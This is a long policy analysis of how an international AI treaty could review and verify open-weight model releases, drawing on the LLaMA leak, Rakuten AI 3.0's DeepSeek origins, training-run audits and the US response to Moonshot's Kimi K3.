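A treaty could therefore set an absolute limit and allow one exception, for a model no more dangerous than one that is already public. The reviewers would have to give both models the same further training before comparing them. OpenAI gave further training to gpt-oss but not to the three rival open models, so it probably overstated how much danger gpt-oss added. That mistake is a cautious one for a company deciding on its own release, but a treaty body that made it would refuse some models that qualify for the exception.

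The limit also needs a margin for chance. TroubleshootingBench has 52 questions, so the 95 per cent confidence interval for a model that scores 30 per cent extends about 12 points either way. If the limit were the expert score of 36.4 per cent, a model would have to score about 24 per cent or less for reviewers to be confident that its true score was below the limit. Longer tests would narrow the margin, but good questions are expensive because experts have to write them and keep them off the internet.

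The 14 business days that OpenAI allowed for changes would be too short for a full review. Sixty days might be enough, with one 30-day extension for difficult cases. Since leading open models trail closed ones by about four to seven months, a 60-day review would be a noticeable but not crippling delay.

A developer whose model failed should be able to appeal to a second team that took no part in the first tests. A member state should also have a short period, perhaps two weeks, to challenge an approval with new evidence. Unlike a mistaken refusal, a mistaken approval can't be reversed after the weights are released, so the weights should stay private until any appeal or challenge is over.

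### Leaks, vetoes and small developers

Developers will worry that an international reviewer might leak their weights. If the model passes, a leak would do modest damage, since the developer was about to give the weights to everyone. The greater danger is the theft of a model that failed, or of the version the testers made more harmful. This is a good argument for testing on site and keeping very few copies.

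Most developers keep their training code and data secret even when they publish weights. Article IV requires the technical body to share information about declared training runs with the United States and China, so a company might reasonably fear that a rival government would learn its methods. But a release review could be done with only the weights, the compute records and a list of the models the developer had built on. Inspectors could check the code while supervising the training run.

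Vetoes are a bigger threat to the review. The United States or China could use its veto under the MIRI draft to block a rival's model by claiming the model was dangerous. Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open models, so China would have reason to see an American veto as a trade weapon.

One answer is to make the test results binding unless both governments agree to overrule them. If a model passed, its developer could publish it at the deadline, and if it failed, it would stay private, even if one government objected. The draft would need an exception to its veto to allow this. The governments would still argue over the tests and the passing scores, but they would have to settle these before they knew which company's model would be affected.

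The cost of the review could hurt small developers more than the delay. At $2 per chip-hour, the gpt-oss-120b training run would have cost OpenAI about $4.2 million in chip time. Spending $1 million on an attempt to make the model dangerous would add nearly a quarter to that. If developers had to pay for the review, only large companies could afford to publish, so the treaty's members should fund it.

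Most small developers adapt models that someone else has published, and it would be impossible to review every adaptation, but the review of the original model could cover them. If the technical body had already tested a model by giving it 10²³ FLOP of harmful training, anyone could publish a modified copy without a new review unless the total training since the reviewed version exceeded that amount or used the outputs of a stronger model. This would also deal with a case that METR mentions and OpenAI's threat model left out, in which a biology start-up retrains a model extensively and publishes the result for others to develop further. The scheme's weakness is that it relies on developers to report their compute honestly.

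### Dangers discovered after release

OpenAI acknowledges that its cyber scores are probably lower bounds, because better tools or methods could raise them substantially. The researchers had fairly little specialised data and used simple software around the model. They also did not try to add back the documents that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

After release, the technical body could retest approved models every few months with the latest methods, along with the most widely used modified copies. It could also collect reports of misuse. If it found a dangerous ability, it could warn the software companies or health agencies that would have to defend against it, ask hosting sites to stop distributing the model, and require a wider margin for the next release. Finding models that developers published without a review would be a separate job.

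None of this would remove the copies that people already had, so the objection remains serious. The best response is probably to gain experience with a model while its developer can still withdraw it. A treaty could require the developer to offer the model as a closed service for some months before publishing the weights. This would reveal some kinds of misuse, though not what people could do by training the model further themselves.

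### What the United States and China require now

In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary programme in which companies submit their most advanced models for government review. Officials told American companies at a closed meeting on 4 August that the programme would not test open-weight models, according to The Straits Times' *China's open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, a Bloomberg report based on unnamed sources. The report first describes an exemption for Chinese models but later refers to open-weight models in general, which fits Mitchell's account from the same month.

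The exemption is the reverse of what a release rule would need, because the government would review models that companies can still withdraw but not open-weight models, which they cannot. One practical reason for the exemption is that Chinese developers had little reason to volunteer for an American test. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, also said that the administration wanted to support American open-source AI and that regulation would be obsolete within 48 hours. The risk of obsolescence is a reasonable objection to detailed technical rules, but a weaker one to a general duty to test a model before publishing it, since the tests could change without changing the duty. Amodei had called for mandatory reviews of both open and closed models.

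China has binding rules, but they apply mainly to companies that offer AI services to the public. In The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*, the analyst Poe Zhao says these companies may have to complete a security assessment and a filing before launch, and that regulators can inspect their training data and algorithms. A company that published weights without offering a service might therefore not have these duties. Under China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, developers should check safety during training, but this is only guidance. A Chinese standards body has also begun drafting rules on how developers release and reuse open models, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Open Models Are Becoming a Tool of Chinese Statecraft*.

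### The proposal for joint standards

In June 2026 Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI policy, and Stephen Casper, a lead researcher on *Deep Ignorance*, proposed in The Wire China that the two countries cooperate on open-weight models. The countries would begin with a working group of technical and policy experts, advised by leading developers, that would meet regularly to compare concerns and methods. If this went well, the group could agree on standards for high-risk open models and later discuss limits on dangerous capabilities in both open and closed models.

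They argue mainly that open models require less trust than closed ones, because researchers in either country can download a model and check whether it meets a standard. They add that both governments want open models to succeed and would suffer from the public reaction if one of these models caused a disaster. They also recognise that each government may be tempted to use safety standards against the other's companies.

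The argument about trust applies only after a model is public. A review before release requires access to weights that the developer still keeps secret, so distrust is a problem again. Testers could still practice on published models. American and Chinese testers could each give gpt-oss-120b and a DeepSeek model the same amount of harmful training and compare scores, without either side revealing a secret model. The governments would then learn whether the scores differed widely before a real decision depended on such tests.

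So far, the US and China have agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They announced both in September 2026 and set the next round of talks for November, according to a Reuters report summarised in Slashdot's *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI* (2026). VOA reported in November that the two countries' leaders had agreed on human control of military superintelligence, which is a separate issue from publishing civilian models.

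Late that month, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri was still recommending, in the Caixin opinion piece *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), that the talks take up pre-release duties for developers next. This suggests that the governments had not yet agreed on any such duties. Meanwhile, relations over open models had become more difficult. Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that a notice in late October showed that the US government had ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems, citing supply-chain and data-security risks.

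## The LLaMA leak and Rakuten AI 3.0: checking who released what

Two rival governments that agreed to test models before release would still need to find out when someone had skipped the test. An inspector investigating a suspected breach would have to establish whether the weights had left their developer, who let them out, whether they did so on purpose, and what the model was. Two past cases, neither covered by a treaty, illustrate these questions. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA models, intended for approved researchers, spread across the internet. Three years later, the Japanese company Rakuten published a model without naming the Chinese model it had built on.

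### Public posts and private transfers

A public release is easy to notice because someone who wants many people to use a model has to tell them where to find it. The verification body can also download the model, calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, and look for a match among the models it has reviewed.

The fingerprint stops matching as soon as anyone alters the file. *RakutenAI-3.0-NVFP4*, a page by rakuten-junliu on the hosting site Hugging Face, offers a compressed copy of Rakuten's model that stores most of the weights in 4 bits instead of 8. Compression reduces the files from roughly 671 gigabytes to about 368. The compressed model scored 84.7 per cent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, compared with 85.3 before compression. Hugging Face automatically counts 380 billion parameters in the copy, although the model still has 671 billion. An inspector searching by fingerprint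 or size would miss the copy, and would have to compare the weights to identify it.

A government could also give a closed model to an ally without publishing it. A model the size of DeepSeek-V3 fits on one portable drive, and a gigabit connection can transfer it in about an hour and a half. Inspectors who count chips in the ally's data centres would see nothing unusual, because the treaty would let those data centres run models. Outsiders could compare the model's answers with the original's if the ally sold access to it. If the ally kept it for its intelligence services, the other parties would probably have to rely on a whistleblower or a spy to learn of the transfer.

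Banning private transfers would still make sense, since a ban gives employees a violation to report and the other parties grounds to act. But the parties should not assume they would detect a private transfer. This weakness matters most in a treaty meant to keep a capability from particular states.

### How LLaMA spread

Meta announced LLaMA on 24 February 2023, in four sizes from 7 to 65 billion parameters. Researchers could apply for the weights through an online form, and Meta decided case by case. About a week later, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan that let anyone download the models through BitTorrent, a system in which users share pieces of a file with one another. Another person proposed adding the link to Meta's GitHub page. By mid-March, hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops.

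Meta trained the largest LLaMA on 1.4 trillion tokens, which took about 5.5 × 10²³ FLOP by the usual formula. That is within the MIRI draft's monitored band, so inspectors would have had to approve the run, though not the release.

Nothing suggests that Meta wanted the leak, but outsiders had reason to ask how hard it had tried to prevent one. In June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to the company that it should have known the model would spread, given how few protections it had put in place. A month later Meta published LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download. Someone who knew only the order of events could not have told whether the leak was a trial run or whether Meta had lost control of one model and then changed its policy.

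A state could exploit that ambiguity. Suppose a treaty forbids its members to publish models above a threshold, and one member wants a strong closed model to reach friendly states outside the treaty. One of its intelligence officers copies the weights and posts them anonymously, and the government announces an investigation into the theft. The other parties would have to prove intent to show a violation, and most of the evidence would be in the accused country.

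The parties could make intent less important by requiring states to secure weights above the threshold as well as not publish them. An investigation would then depend on facts that inspectors can check, such as who had access to the weights and whether the access logs are complete. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a study from the research organisation RAND, identifies 38 ways to steal weights and defines five levels of security. The highest level is meant to withstand the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. A treaty could assign one of these levels to each class of closed model.

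It would be better to punish a state for failing to meet the agreed standard or to cooperate with an investigation than to punish it for every leak. Punishing every leak would be unfair to a real victim of espionage, and a rival could steal and publish a model to get its owner sanctioned. Inspectors who check whether a company meets the standard would also learn where its defences are weak, but governments might accept checks by a small team that reports only whether each required measure is in place.

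Developers can make leaks easier to trace by putting a hidden mark in each copy. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called miqu. Arthur Mensch, head of the French company Mistral, confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a compressed and watermarked version of an old Mistral model. If every recipient's copy has a different mark, the leaked file points to one recipient. The mark is weaker evidence against a state, which could choose whose copy to leak. Someone with two copies could also compare them to find the marks.

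Meta's difficulty began before the leak, when it sent the weights to people whose computers it did not control. A treaty could therefore treat sharing weights with outsiders who can copy them as publication. Under that rule, Meta's original research programme would have counted as a release. Researchers would lose some freedom because they would have to study the model on the developer's machines, but the rule would be much easier to apply than one that depended on how carefully each recipient had behaved.

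### What Rakuten's configuration file showed

Rakuten AI 3.0 came out on 17 March 2026 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use and modify the model. Rakuten (2026) called it Japan's largest high-performance AI model and said that GENIAC, a government programme, had paid part of the training cost. The company credited "the best from the open source community" without saying whose work this was. Mynavi News' *楽天、GENIACプロジェクトの一環として開発されたAIモデル「Rakuten AI 3.0」提供開始* (2026) reported that Rakuten had started from an existing community model, but did not name it either.

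The model's answers made Japanese users suspicious. World Journal's *日最強「國產大模型」被扒全是中國代碼* (2026), citing a Chinese news site, reports that the model gave China's claim to the disputed Senkaku Islands alongside Japan's and listed Japanese war crimes. This was weak evidence, since a model from any country could learn such answers from history books.

The configuration file, a short text file that software needs to load the weights, was better evidence. KOCPC, a technology site, reports that within a day users found that it listed the model type as "deepseek_v3". It also listed a hidden size of 7,168, the same as DeepSeek-V3's. Hidden size is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token inside the model. Rakuten's model card lists 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, which also matches DeepSeek-V3. According to World Journal, Rakuten had left out DeepSeek's licence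 and added it after users complained. The omission was easy to correct because the licence permits commercial use and modification.

A configuration file describes a model's design but not its training. If a company trained a new model from scratch on DeepSeek-V3's design, its file would look the same as V3's. A dishonest company could also disguise its file by renaming the fields and supplying its own loading software. Nor does the design identify the exact parent model. The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* reports that every model DeepSeek released between V3 and V4, including R1 and V3.1, kept V3's basic design.

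The matching design, the belated licence and the reported use of an existing model are together strong evidence that Rakuten built on the V3 family, but they don't show how much training it added. The MIRI draft limits post-training to 10²³ FLOP, which would allow a developer to train a model of this size on about 450 billion more tokens. Rakuten's launch release and model card give no token count. The Japanese government subsidised the computing, so its programme may hold records of the chip-hours, which would answer the question better than any study of the files.

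Other developers routinely disclose the parent model. Rakuten compared its model with ABEJA-QwQ32b-Reasoning-Japanese and GPT-OSS-Swallow-120B, whose names include the Alibaba and OpenAI models they came from. A treaty could require such a declaration for every published model. This would take an honest developer almost no effort, and the verification body would need the declaration to let lightly modified copies of a reviewed model skip a second review.

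### Comparing the weights

An inspector can check a model's declared parent by comparing the two models' weights. Developers normally start training from random weights, and two models with different starting weights end up with different final weights, even if their design and training data are identical. A fine-tuned model's weights usually stay close to its parent's. The simplest test measures how similar the weights are in each layer. A cheat can defeat it by reordering the model's internal units, which moves the weights around without changing the model's answers. A more robust test pairs up units that respond to the same text in the same way before comparing the models.

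*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents two tests of whether models were trained independently. The paper compared all 210 pairs among 21 open models and correctly identified every pair with a common origin. If nobody has disguised the models, the first test gives the exact probability that two independently trained models would look so similar by chance. The second test works on disguised models and even matched a small Llama model to the larger one Meta had cut down to make it, but its error rate rests on experiment rather than proof. The perfect score is encouraging, but 210 pairs is little experience on which to base an accusation against a government that has had years to prepare a disguise.

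If the suspect only sells access to its model, the inspector has to compare the models' answers instead. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) reports a test of this method on more than 600 models of up to 4 billion parameters. Of the models flagged as copies or descendants of another, 90 to 95 per cent were, and the method found 80 to 90 per cent of all the descendants. That is accurate enough for deciding whom to inspect, but too many accusations would be false to justify punishment on this evidence alone. The proportion of false accusations would rise if only a few of the models tested were descendants.

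Weight comparison also misses distillation. If an inspector tested the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, the weights would match those of the Qwen model it was built on and show no trace of R1. Answers phrased like another model's might suggest that model was the teacher, but many models have learned from the same teachers.

The inspector also needs the parent's weights, which is a problem if an anonymous post might be a rival's closed model. Its developer could bring the model to a sealed facility and run the comparison under supervision, but might bring the wrong file. The verification body should therefore record fingerprints of closed models above the threshold in advance, so that it can later confirm it has the right one.

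### Two models with files of the same size

Suppose a developer asks to publish a model with the design of DeepSeek-V3 and declares that it used 4 trillion training tokens:

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (4 × 10¹²) ≈ 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP

This is just under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If the developer really used 14.8 trillion tokens, as DeepSeek did, the run took 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than three times the cap. At one byte per parameter, the files come to 671 gigabytes in both cases, because training changes the values of the weights but not their number. The files also need not include a record of how much text the model has processed.

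Test scores would not settle whether a model came from an illegal run, because a legal run with better methods or a strong teacher model could also score highly. The model with more training should normally do better, but the longer run uses only 3.7 times as much compute. If training efficiency triples every year, as in the estimate that Scher and colleagues cite, 14 months of progress would make up the difference.

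DeepSeek's own V3.1, released in August 2025, is a real example. DeepSeek made it by training V3 on a further 840 billion tokens. By the usual formula, the extra training took about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly twice what the MIRI draft would allow for post-training. V3.1 has as many parameters as V3, and outsiders know about the extra training because DeepSeek announced it.

### Records and reruns

The two hypothetical runs would look very different in a data centre's records. The estimates below assume that the chips work as fast as DeepSeek's did and draw about a kilowatt each, the ratio Koopmanschap and Barten use for large sites.

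| | 4 trillion tokens | 14.8 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 8.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Size of the published files | 671 GB | 671 GB |
| Chip-hours | 720,000 | 2.66 million |
| Time on 2,048 chips | 15 days | 54 days |
| Electricity | 0.7 GWh | 2.7 GWh |

Cloud companies already collect most of this information to bill their customers, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates such records as usable now. But they don't cover a company's own data centres, and no single provider can see all of a run split between several. Nvidia's H100 chips also count the operations they perform, but Nvidia designed the counters for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. The survey cites an estimate that a tamper-resistant meter would take 18 months to four years to develop, and another four years to reach enough chips.

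Records of this kind show how heavily the chips were used but not what they were used for. A developer could admit that its chips ran for 54 days and claim that they were used to answer customers' questions for 39 of them. According to the same survey, software can distinguish AI training from other work with 95 per cent accuracy, but only where the operator cooperates. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator that disguises training as something else.

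An inspector can check what the chips did by repeating part of the declared run. During training, the developer saves a copy of the weights at regular intervals and keeps the data and settings used in between. The inspector picks an interval, starts from the saved copy, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the next saved copy. The two will rarely match exactly, because chips round numbers slightly differently from one run to the next, so the inspector has to allow small differences.

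Suppose the developer divides the declared run into 1,000 intervals of 4 billion tokens, and the inspector repeats 20 of them at random. This takes 2 per cent of the original compute, or about seven hours on the same 2,048 chips. If the developer invented a tenth of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one is:

1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 88 per cent

A careful cheat would invent only one interval. It could carry out most of the declared run honestly, then insert weights from a secret, longer run as if the last interval had produced them. A random sample of 20 intervals would include that one only 2 per cent of the time. But the weights would change far more in that interval than in any other, so the inspector should also repeat the intervals with the largest changes. Jia and colleagues (2021) proposed this kind of check in *Proof-of-Learning*. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You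 Think* (Fang and colleagues, 2023) described ways to forge the records.

Inspectors could make forgery harder by supplying the random starting weights, which would stop a developer from secretly starting with a model it had already trained. They should also combine reruns with chip records. A developer that cheated would then need both a convincing false history of the model and an explanation for 39 days of computing.

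Treaty proposals cover such audits unevenly. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, three include reruns of declared work, among them the MIRI draft. Four include cryptographic proof of training, which would let a developer prove what it ran without revealing its data or code. Al Ramiah and colleagues' "pause button" and *A Narrow Path* include neither. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* counts cryptographic proof among the least mature tools, so reruns look more practical for now.

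Koopmanschap and Barten describe audits as a way to catch false declarations after the fact. That is late for a training cap, because the model already exists, but an audit can still help enforce a release rule if the developer has to pass it before publishing the weights.

Reruns are impossible if the developer never kept the necessary records, which may be the case for many legacy models, or if it is outside the treaty and refuses to share them. For a closed legacy model, the verification body could assume that training exceeded the threshold unless the developer's records show otherwise. Alternatively, it could ignore compute and decide whether to allow release based on pre-release tests. If a developer outside the treaty has already published the model, the verification body can only estimate the compute used.

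### Remedies after a release

The quickest response to an unlawful release is to have hosting sites remove the files. Most people get open models from a few large sites, so removal would deter casual users and companies that want to stay within the law. Meta tried something similar in March 2023, when it sent GitHub a copyright notice against a tool that downloaded the leaked LLaMA files. The models remained available because BitTorrent users could keep sharing their copies.

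Copyright also doesn't help against a deliberate release, because it depends on an owner who objects, and a developer that publishes under a licence such as Apache 2.0 has given everyone permission to pass the model on. Treaty members would need their own laws to order a removal. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* states that Washington currently has no legal tool for controlling model weights. Even the unenforced Diffusion rule exempts published weights. A site in a non-party state could ignore a removal order, and all sites would have to look for compressed and renamed copies as well as the original.

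Limits on commercial hosting would probably achieve more. The parties could ban cloud companies from running the model for customers and enforce the ban in the large data centres that inspectors already visit. If a company offered the model under another name, inspectors could compare its answers with those of the published version. The ban would keep the model out of most commercial products, but a small group could still run it. For example, rakuten-junliu ran the compressed Rakuten model on eight H100s, half the number that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored sites.

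Sanctions on whoever released the model might deter the next release. Scher and colleagues list economic sanctions and visa bans among the ordinary means of pressure in their draft. These could hurt a company with customers or investors abroad, though sanctions on a developer in a non-party state would be harder to agree on and enforce. Neither measure can be used against an anonymous group until someone identifies it.

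None of these measures recalls existing copies, so a government that wants a particular model to become public succeeds on the day of release, and may consider the sanctions that follow acceptable. To deter it, the other parties would have to agree on severe penalties before any release and convince it that they would impose them even if it claimed the model had been stolen.

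## Kimi K3: how states respond to another country's open release

Penalties that a treaty's members agree in advance do not bind a country that never joined. The nearest real case of a release by such a country is Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026 and then published for anyone to download. American officials treated it as a threat, but its release broke no agreement between the two countries. The American response over the next four months is evidence of how a treaty's members might respond to a non-member's release. The comparison is imperfect because the United States acted alone and had accepted no limits on its own companies.

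### How K3 compared with closed models

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, the model's description on Hugging Face, lists 2.8 trillion parameters, with 104 billion active per token. It also compares K3 with the leading closed models of the time.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work, per cent) | 88.3 | 88.0 | 88.8 | 84.6 |
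| DeepSWE (software engineering, per cent) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 | 59.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional tasks, rating) | 1686 | 1747 | 1736 | 1593 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without tools (expert questions, per cent) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 | 49.8 |
| CritPt (physics research problems, per cent) | 23.4 | 28.6 | 32.3 | 20.9 |

Some of these scores come from Moonshot's own tests, and the models ran with different agent software, so small differences mean little. The GDPval ratings come from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. On the usual scale for such ratings, a 61-point gap means a judge would prefer K3's work to Fable 5's about 41 per cent of the time.

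K3 was weaker in some areas that matter to a treaty. According to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, K3's cyber skills were far behind those of frontier models in an independent British test, and it also lagged in mathematics.

Moonshot's description gives no number of training tokens, so outsiders cannot apply the usual formula directly. With 104 billion active parameters, a run passes the MIRI cap of 10²⁴ FLOP after only 1.6 trillion tokens, which is very little text for a model of this quality. If Moonshot used as many tokens as DeepSeek used for V3, the figure would be:

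6 × (104 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

K3 therefore almost certainly exceeded the cap, perhaps by a factor of nine or more.

### What Washington alleged

On 22 July, before the weights were public, Michael Kratsios, the White House director of science and technology policy, said the US government had information that Moonshot had used Anthropic's Fable model to help develop K3. He said Moonshot had done this through an internal platform that switched between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection. He also alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, which US export controls restrict, and had used similar hardware in Thailand, potentially for training. A day later, Hamit (2026) reported in *White House accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing US technology* that Moonshot had not publicly responded and that Beijing had rejected similar accusations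 before. In a press release of 31 July, the House Homeland Security Committee said more cautiously that Moonshot "may have" operated a covert platform.

The public evidence for distillation is suggestive at best. The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* describes a screenshot in which K3 called itself Claude, the name of Anthropic's models, and an analysis by Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, in which K3 did this in a significant share of its answers. A model could learn to do this from web pages that contain Claude's answers. Anthropic had accused Moonshot in February of collecting more than 3.4 million exchanges with Claude through fake accounts, but that was months before Fable appeared. In *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*, Shen (2026) interviewed researchers who said the distillation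 claim lacked evidence.

Some experts also doubted that Fable could have been the main source of K3's abilities, because the two models launched so close together. The short gap makes it unlikely that Fable shaped K3's long pre-training. It is weaker evidence against the claim that Moonshot used Fable's answers in post-training, because that kind of fine-tuning can take only days, according to DeepSeek's figures.

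### The American response up to late November

The US government had shown in June how quickly it could stop a closed model. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to Fable 5 or its sister model Mythos 5. Khawam (2026) recounts in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it could not check every user's nationality. Nobody could switch off K3 in this way once Moonshot had published its weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open models, but only if they are applied at the right choke points.

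The administration first talked about sanctions. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 21 July that it would consider them, along with the Commerce Department's export blacklist, for foreign companies whose actions amounted to intellectual property theft. The Straits Times' *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms* describes an April bill in Congress under which the government would identify Chinese and Russian organisations that improperly copy American models, and then consider sanctions.

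In the United States, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and organisations signed a letter opposing sweeping restrictions on open models, according to Lawfare, an online journal of law and national security. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* agrees that a ban would be a terrible idea but argues that developers of open models should still have to reduce foreseeable risks.

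On 16 November the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the strongest measure of the autumn, a rule aimed at Chinese companies that train models on American chips in other countries' data centres. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that data centres and chip exporters must check who owns or controls their customers. Sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil will need new licences, because the Commerce Secretary sees a high risk that buyers there will divert the chips. Associated Press' *Trump Administration Moves to Block China from Indirect Access* (2026) describes the rule as a restriction on remote access to American chips. The rule addresses the kind of arrangement that Kratsios alleged in Thailand, but it does not restrict K3 itself.

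Officials also discussed making American companies state on their websites that they use Chinese models, as a way to discourage use without new restrictions, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support. It also reported that officials had stopped short of punitive action against Chinese AI companies.

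On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published the results of a seven-month investigation, with 12 recommendations. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that the committees want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. The committees did not recommend banning ordinary companies from using the models.

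By then Moonshot had released a successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It published the model's weights on 4 November, twelve days after it began selling access.

### How widely American companies use Chinese models

The committees conclude that Chinese open models are "widely used" across the American economy. Their main figure comes from OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. In August 2026, open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60 per cent of the American requests there, measured in tokens. *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* (Uren, 2026) notes the committees' warning that such data could greatly understate actual use, because companies can run open models on their own machines without leaving a billing record.

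OpenRouter could also mislead in the other direction. Its customers have chosen a service that makes it easy to switch to a cheaper model, so they may be more likely than other companies to use Chinese ones. The committees looked closely at only three companies:

- Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support. It told CNBC that its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models.
- DoorDash has approved several families of Chinese models. It treats their output as untrusted and checks the model files before use.
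- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5.

The evidence shows that large American companies rely on these models for real products, but not how many do. The companies gave performance, cost, speed and flexibility as their reasons. The report found that American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. That gap does not apply to K3. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that Moonshot did not price K3 as a discount substitute.

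### Six responses to an outside release

A treaty's members would have broadly the same options as the United States, and they could also change the treaty's own limits.

| Response | Does it prevent the next release? | Does it slow use of the published model? |
|---|---|---|
| Denying chips, cloud access or chipmaking tools | It delays larger models but not improved versions of existing ones | Yes, in the countries denied chips |
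| Sanctions on the developer | Possibly, if the company needs foreign business | Yes, among large commercial hosts |
| Bans on hosting or use | No | Yes, among companies that obey the law |
| Publishing a safer rival | No | Yes, if the rival is as good and as cheap |
| Investing in defence | No | No |
| Lowering the treaty's limits | No | No |

**Chips, cloud access and tools.** FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours strict export controls, argues that the controls delay and degrade China's ability to train frontier models. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power but points out that developers can also improve models by making training more efficient. K3 is consistent with both views. If Kratsios was right about the GB300 servers, Moonshot got restricted chips despite the controls;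 if not, it approached the frontier without the best chips. Either way, the controls did not prevent the release, though K3 might have come earlier or been stronger without them.

A country outside the treaty would not need many chips for the illustrative run of 9.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At the speed of DeepSeek's H800s, the run would take 7.5 million chip-hours, or about five months on 2,048 chips. To prevent it, members would have to stop a few thousand chips from reaching the country and keep its companies from renting chips elsewhere. Controls on chipmaking tools would take years to have an effect, since they don't affect chips the country already owns, but they would be harder to evade because so few firms make the tools.

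A developer can also release a better model without another large training run. Kimi K3.1 Pro is K3 with more post-training, according to news.at's *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Moonshot reports that the model's score on its own test of long programming tasks rose from 56 to 61 per cent. *JFinBench* (2026), an outside test based on Japanese financial exams, found an improvement of 3.5 points. The gains were modest but came within about three months. Chip controls are poorly suited to stopping this kind of work.

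Members could also block a non-party's developers from using the members' strongest models, to make distillation harder. This would delay the next release only if the developer depends on distillation. The block would also be difficult to enforce. Anthropic says three Chinese companies created more than 24,000 fake accounts to reach Claude.

Chip shortages slow the use of a published model. The Insider reports that Moonshot had to stop registering new users within days of K3's launch because it lacked computing capacity. Once the weights were public, others could supply that capacity. Nvidia, whose best chips Moonshot is not allowed to buy, offers K3 on its own trial service. K3 could also be run on clusters that the MIRI draft would leave unmonitored, which can have up to the computing speed of sixteen H100 chips. The weights, published at 4 bits each, take up about 1.4 terabytes, slightly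 more than the memory of sixteen H100s. But sixteen of Nvidia's H200 chips, which calculate at the same speed and have more memory, would hold the model easily. A treaty meant to keep such models off small clusters would therefore have to limit memory as well as speed.

Small-scale use would remain possible and can still be valuable. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) argues that open models reduce the computing power Chinese manufacturers need to deploy AI, so even successful controls on training may not keep China from gaining an industrial advantage.

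**Sanctions on the developer.** Treaty members could threaten to cut Moonshot off from foreign investors and customers, which might make it hesitate before publishing its next model. The company could lose funding. Dawn's *China's Moonshot unveils world's 'largest' open AI model, Kimi K3* cites a Bloomberg report that it was seeking $2 billion from investors ahead of a possible share listing in Hong Kong. But The Washington Times (2026) cites a think-tank report that counts at least seven Chinese developers with powerful models that anyone can download. Members would have to threaten all of them, or the state that lets them publish.

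Sanctions could also affect existing copies through the licence. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company with revenue of more than $20 million a year needs a separate agreement with Moonshot before it can offer K3.1 Pro to customers as a service. If sanctions forbade American companies to deal with Moonshot, large American cloud providers could not lawfully get that agreement. A company that runs the model for its own use would not need one. Sanctions would not have this effect if the next developer chose a licence without conditions.

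Outlook India's *US Lawmakers Eye Curbs on Chinese AI as Tech Rivalry Deepens* gives two reasons why the United States has found it difficult to ban the hosting or use of Chinese open-weight models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks a general ban could violate free-speech protections, since the models are freely available online. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security says the administration may worry about hurting start-ups that depend on the models. Both prefer rules on government purchasing, which avoid most of the legal problem because a government can choose its own suppliers.

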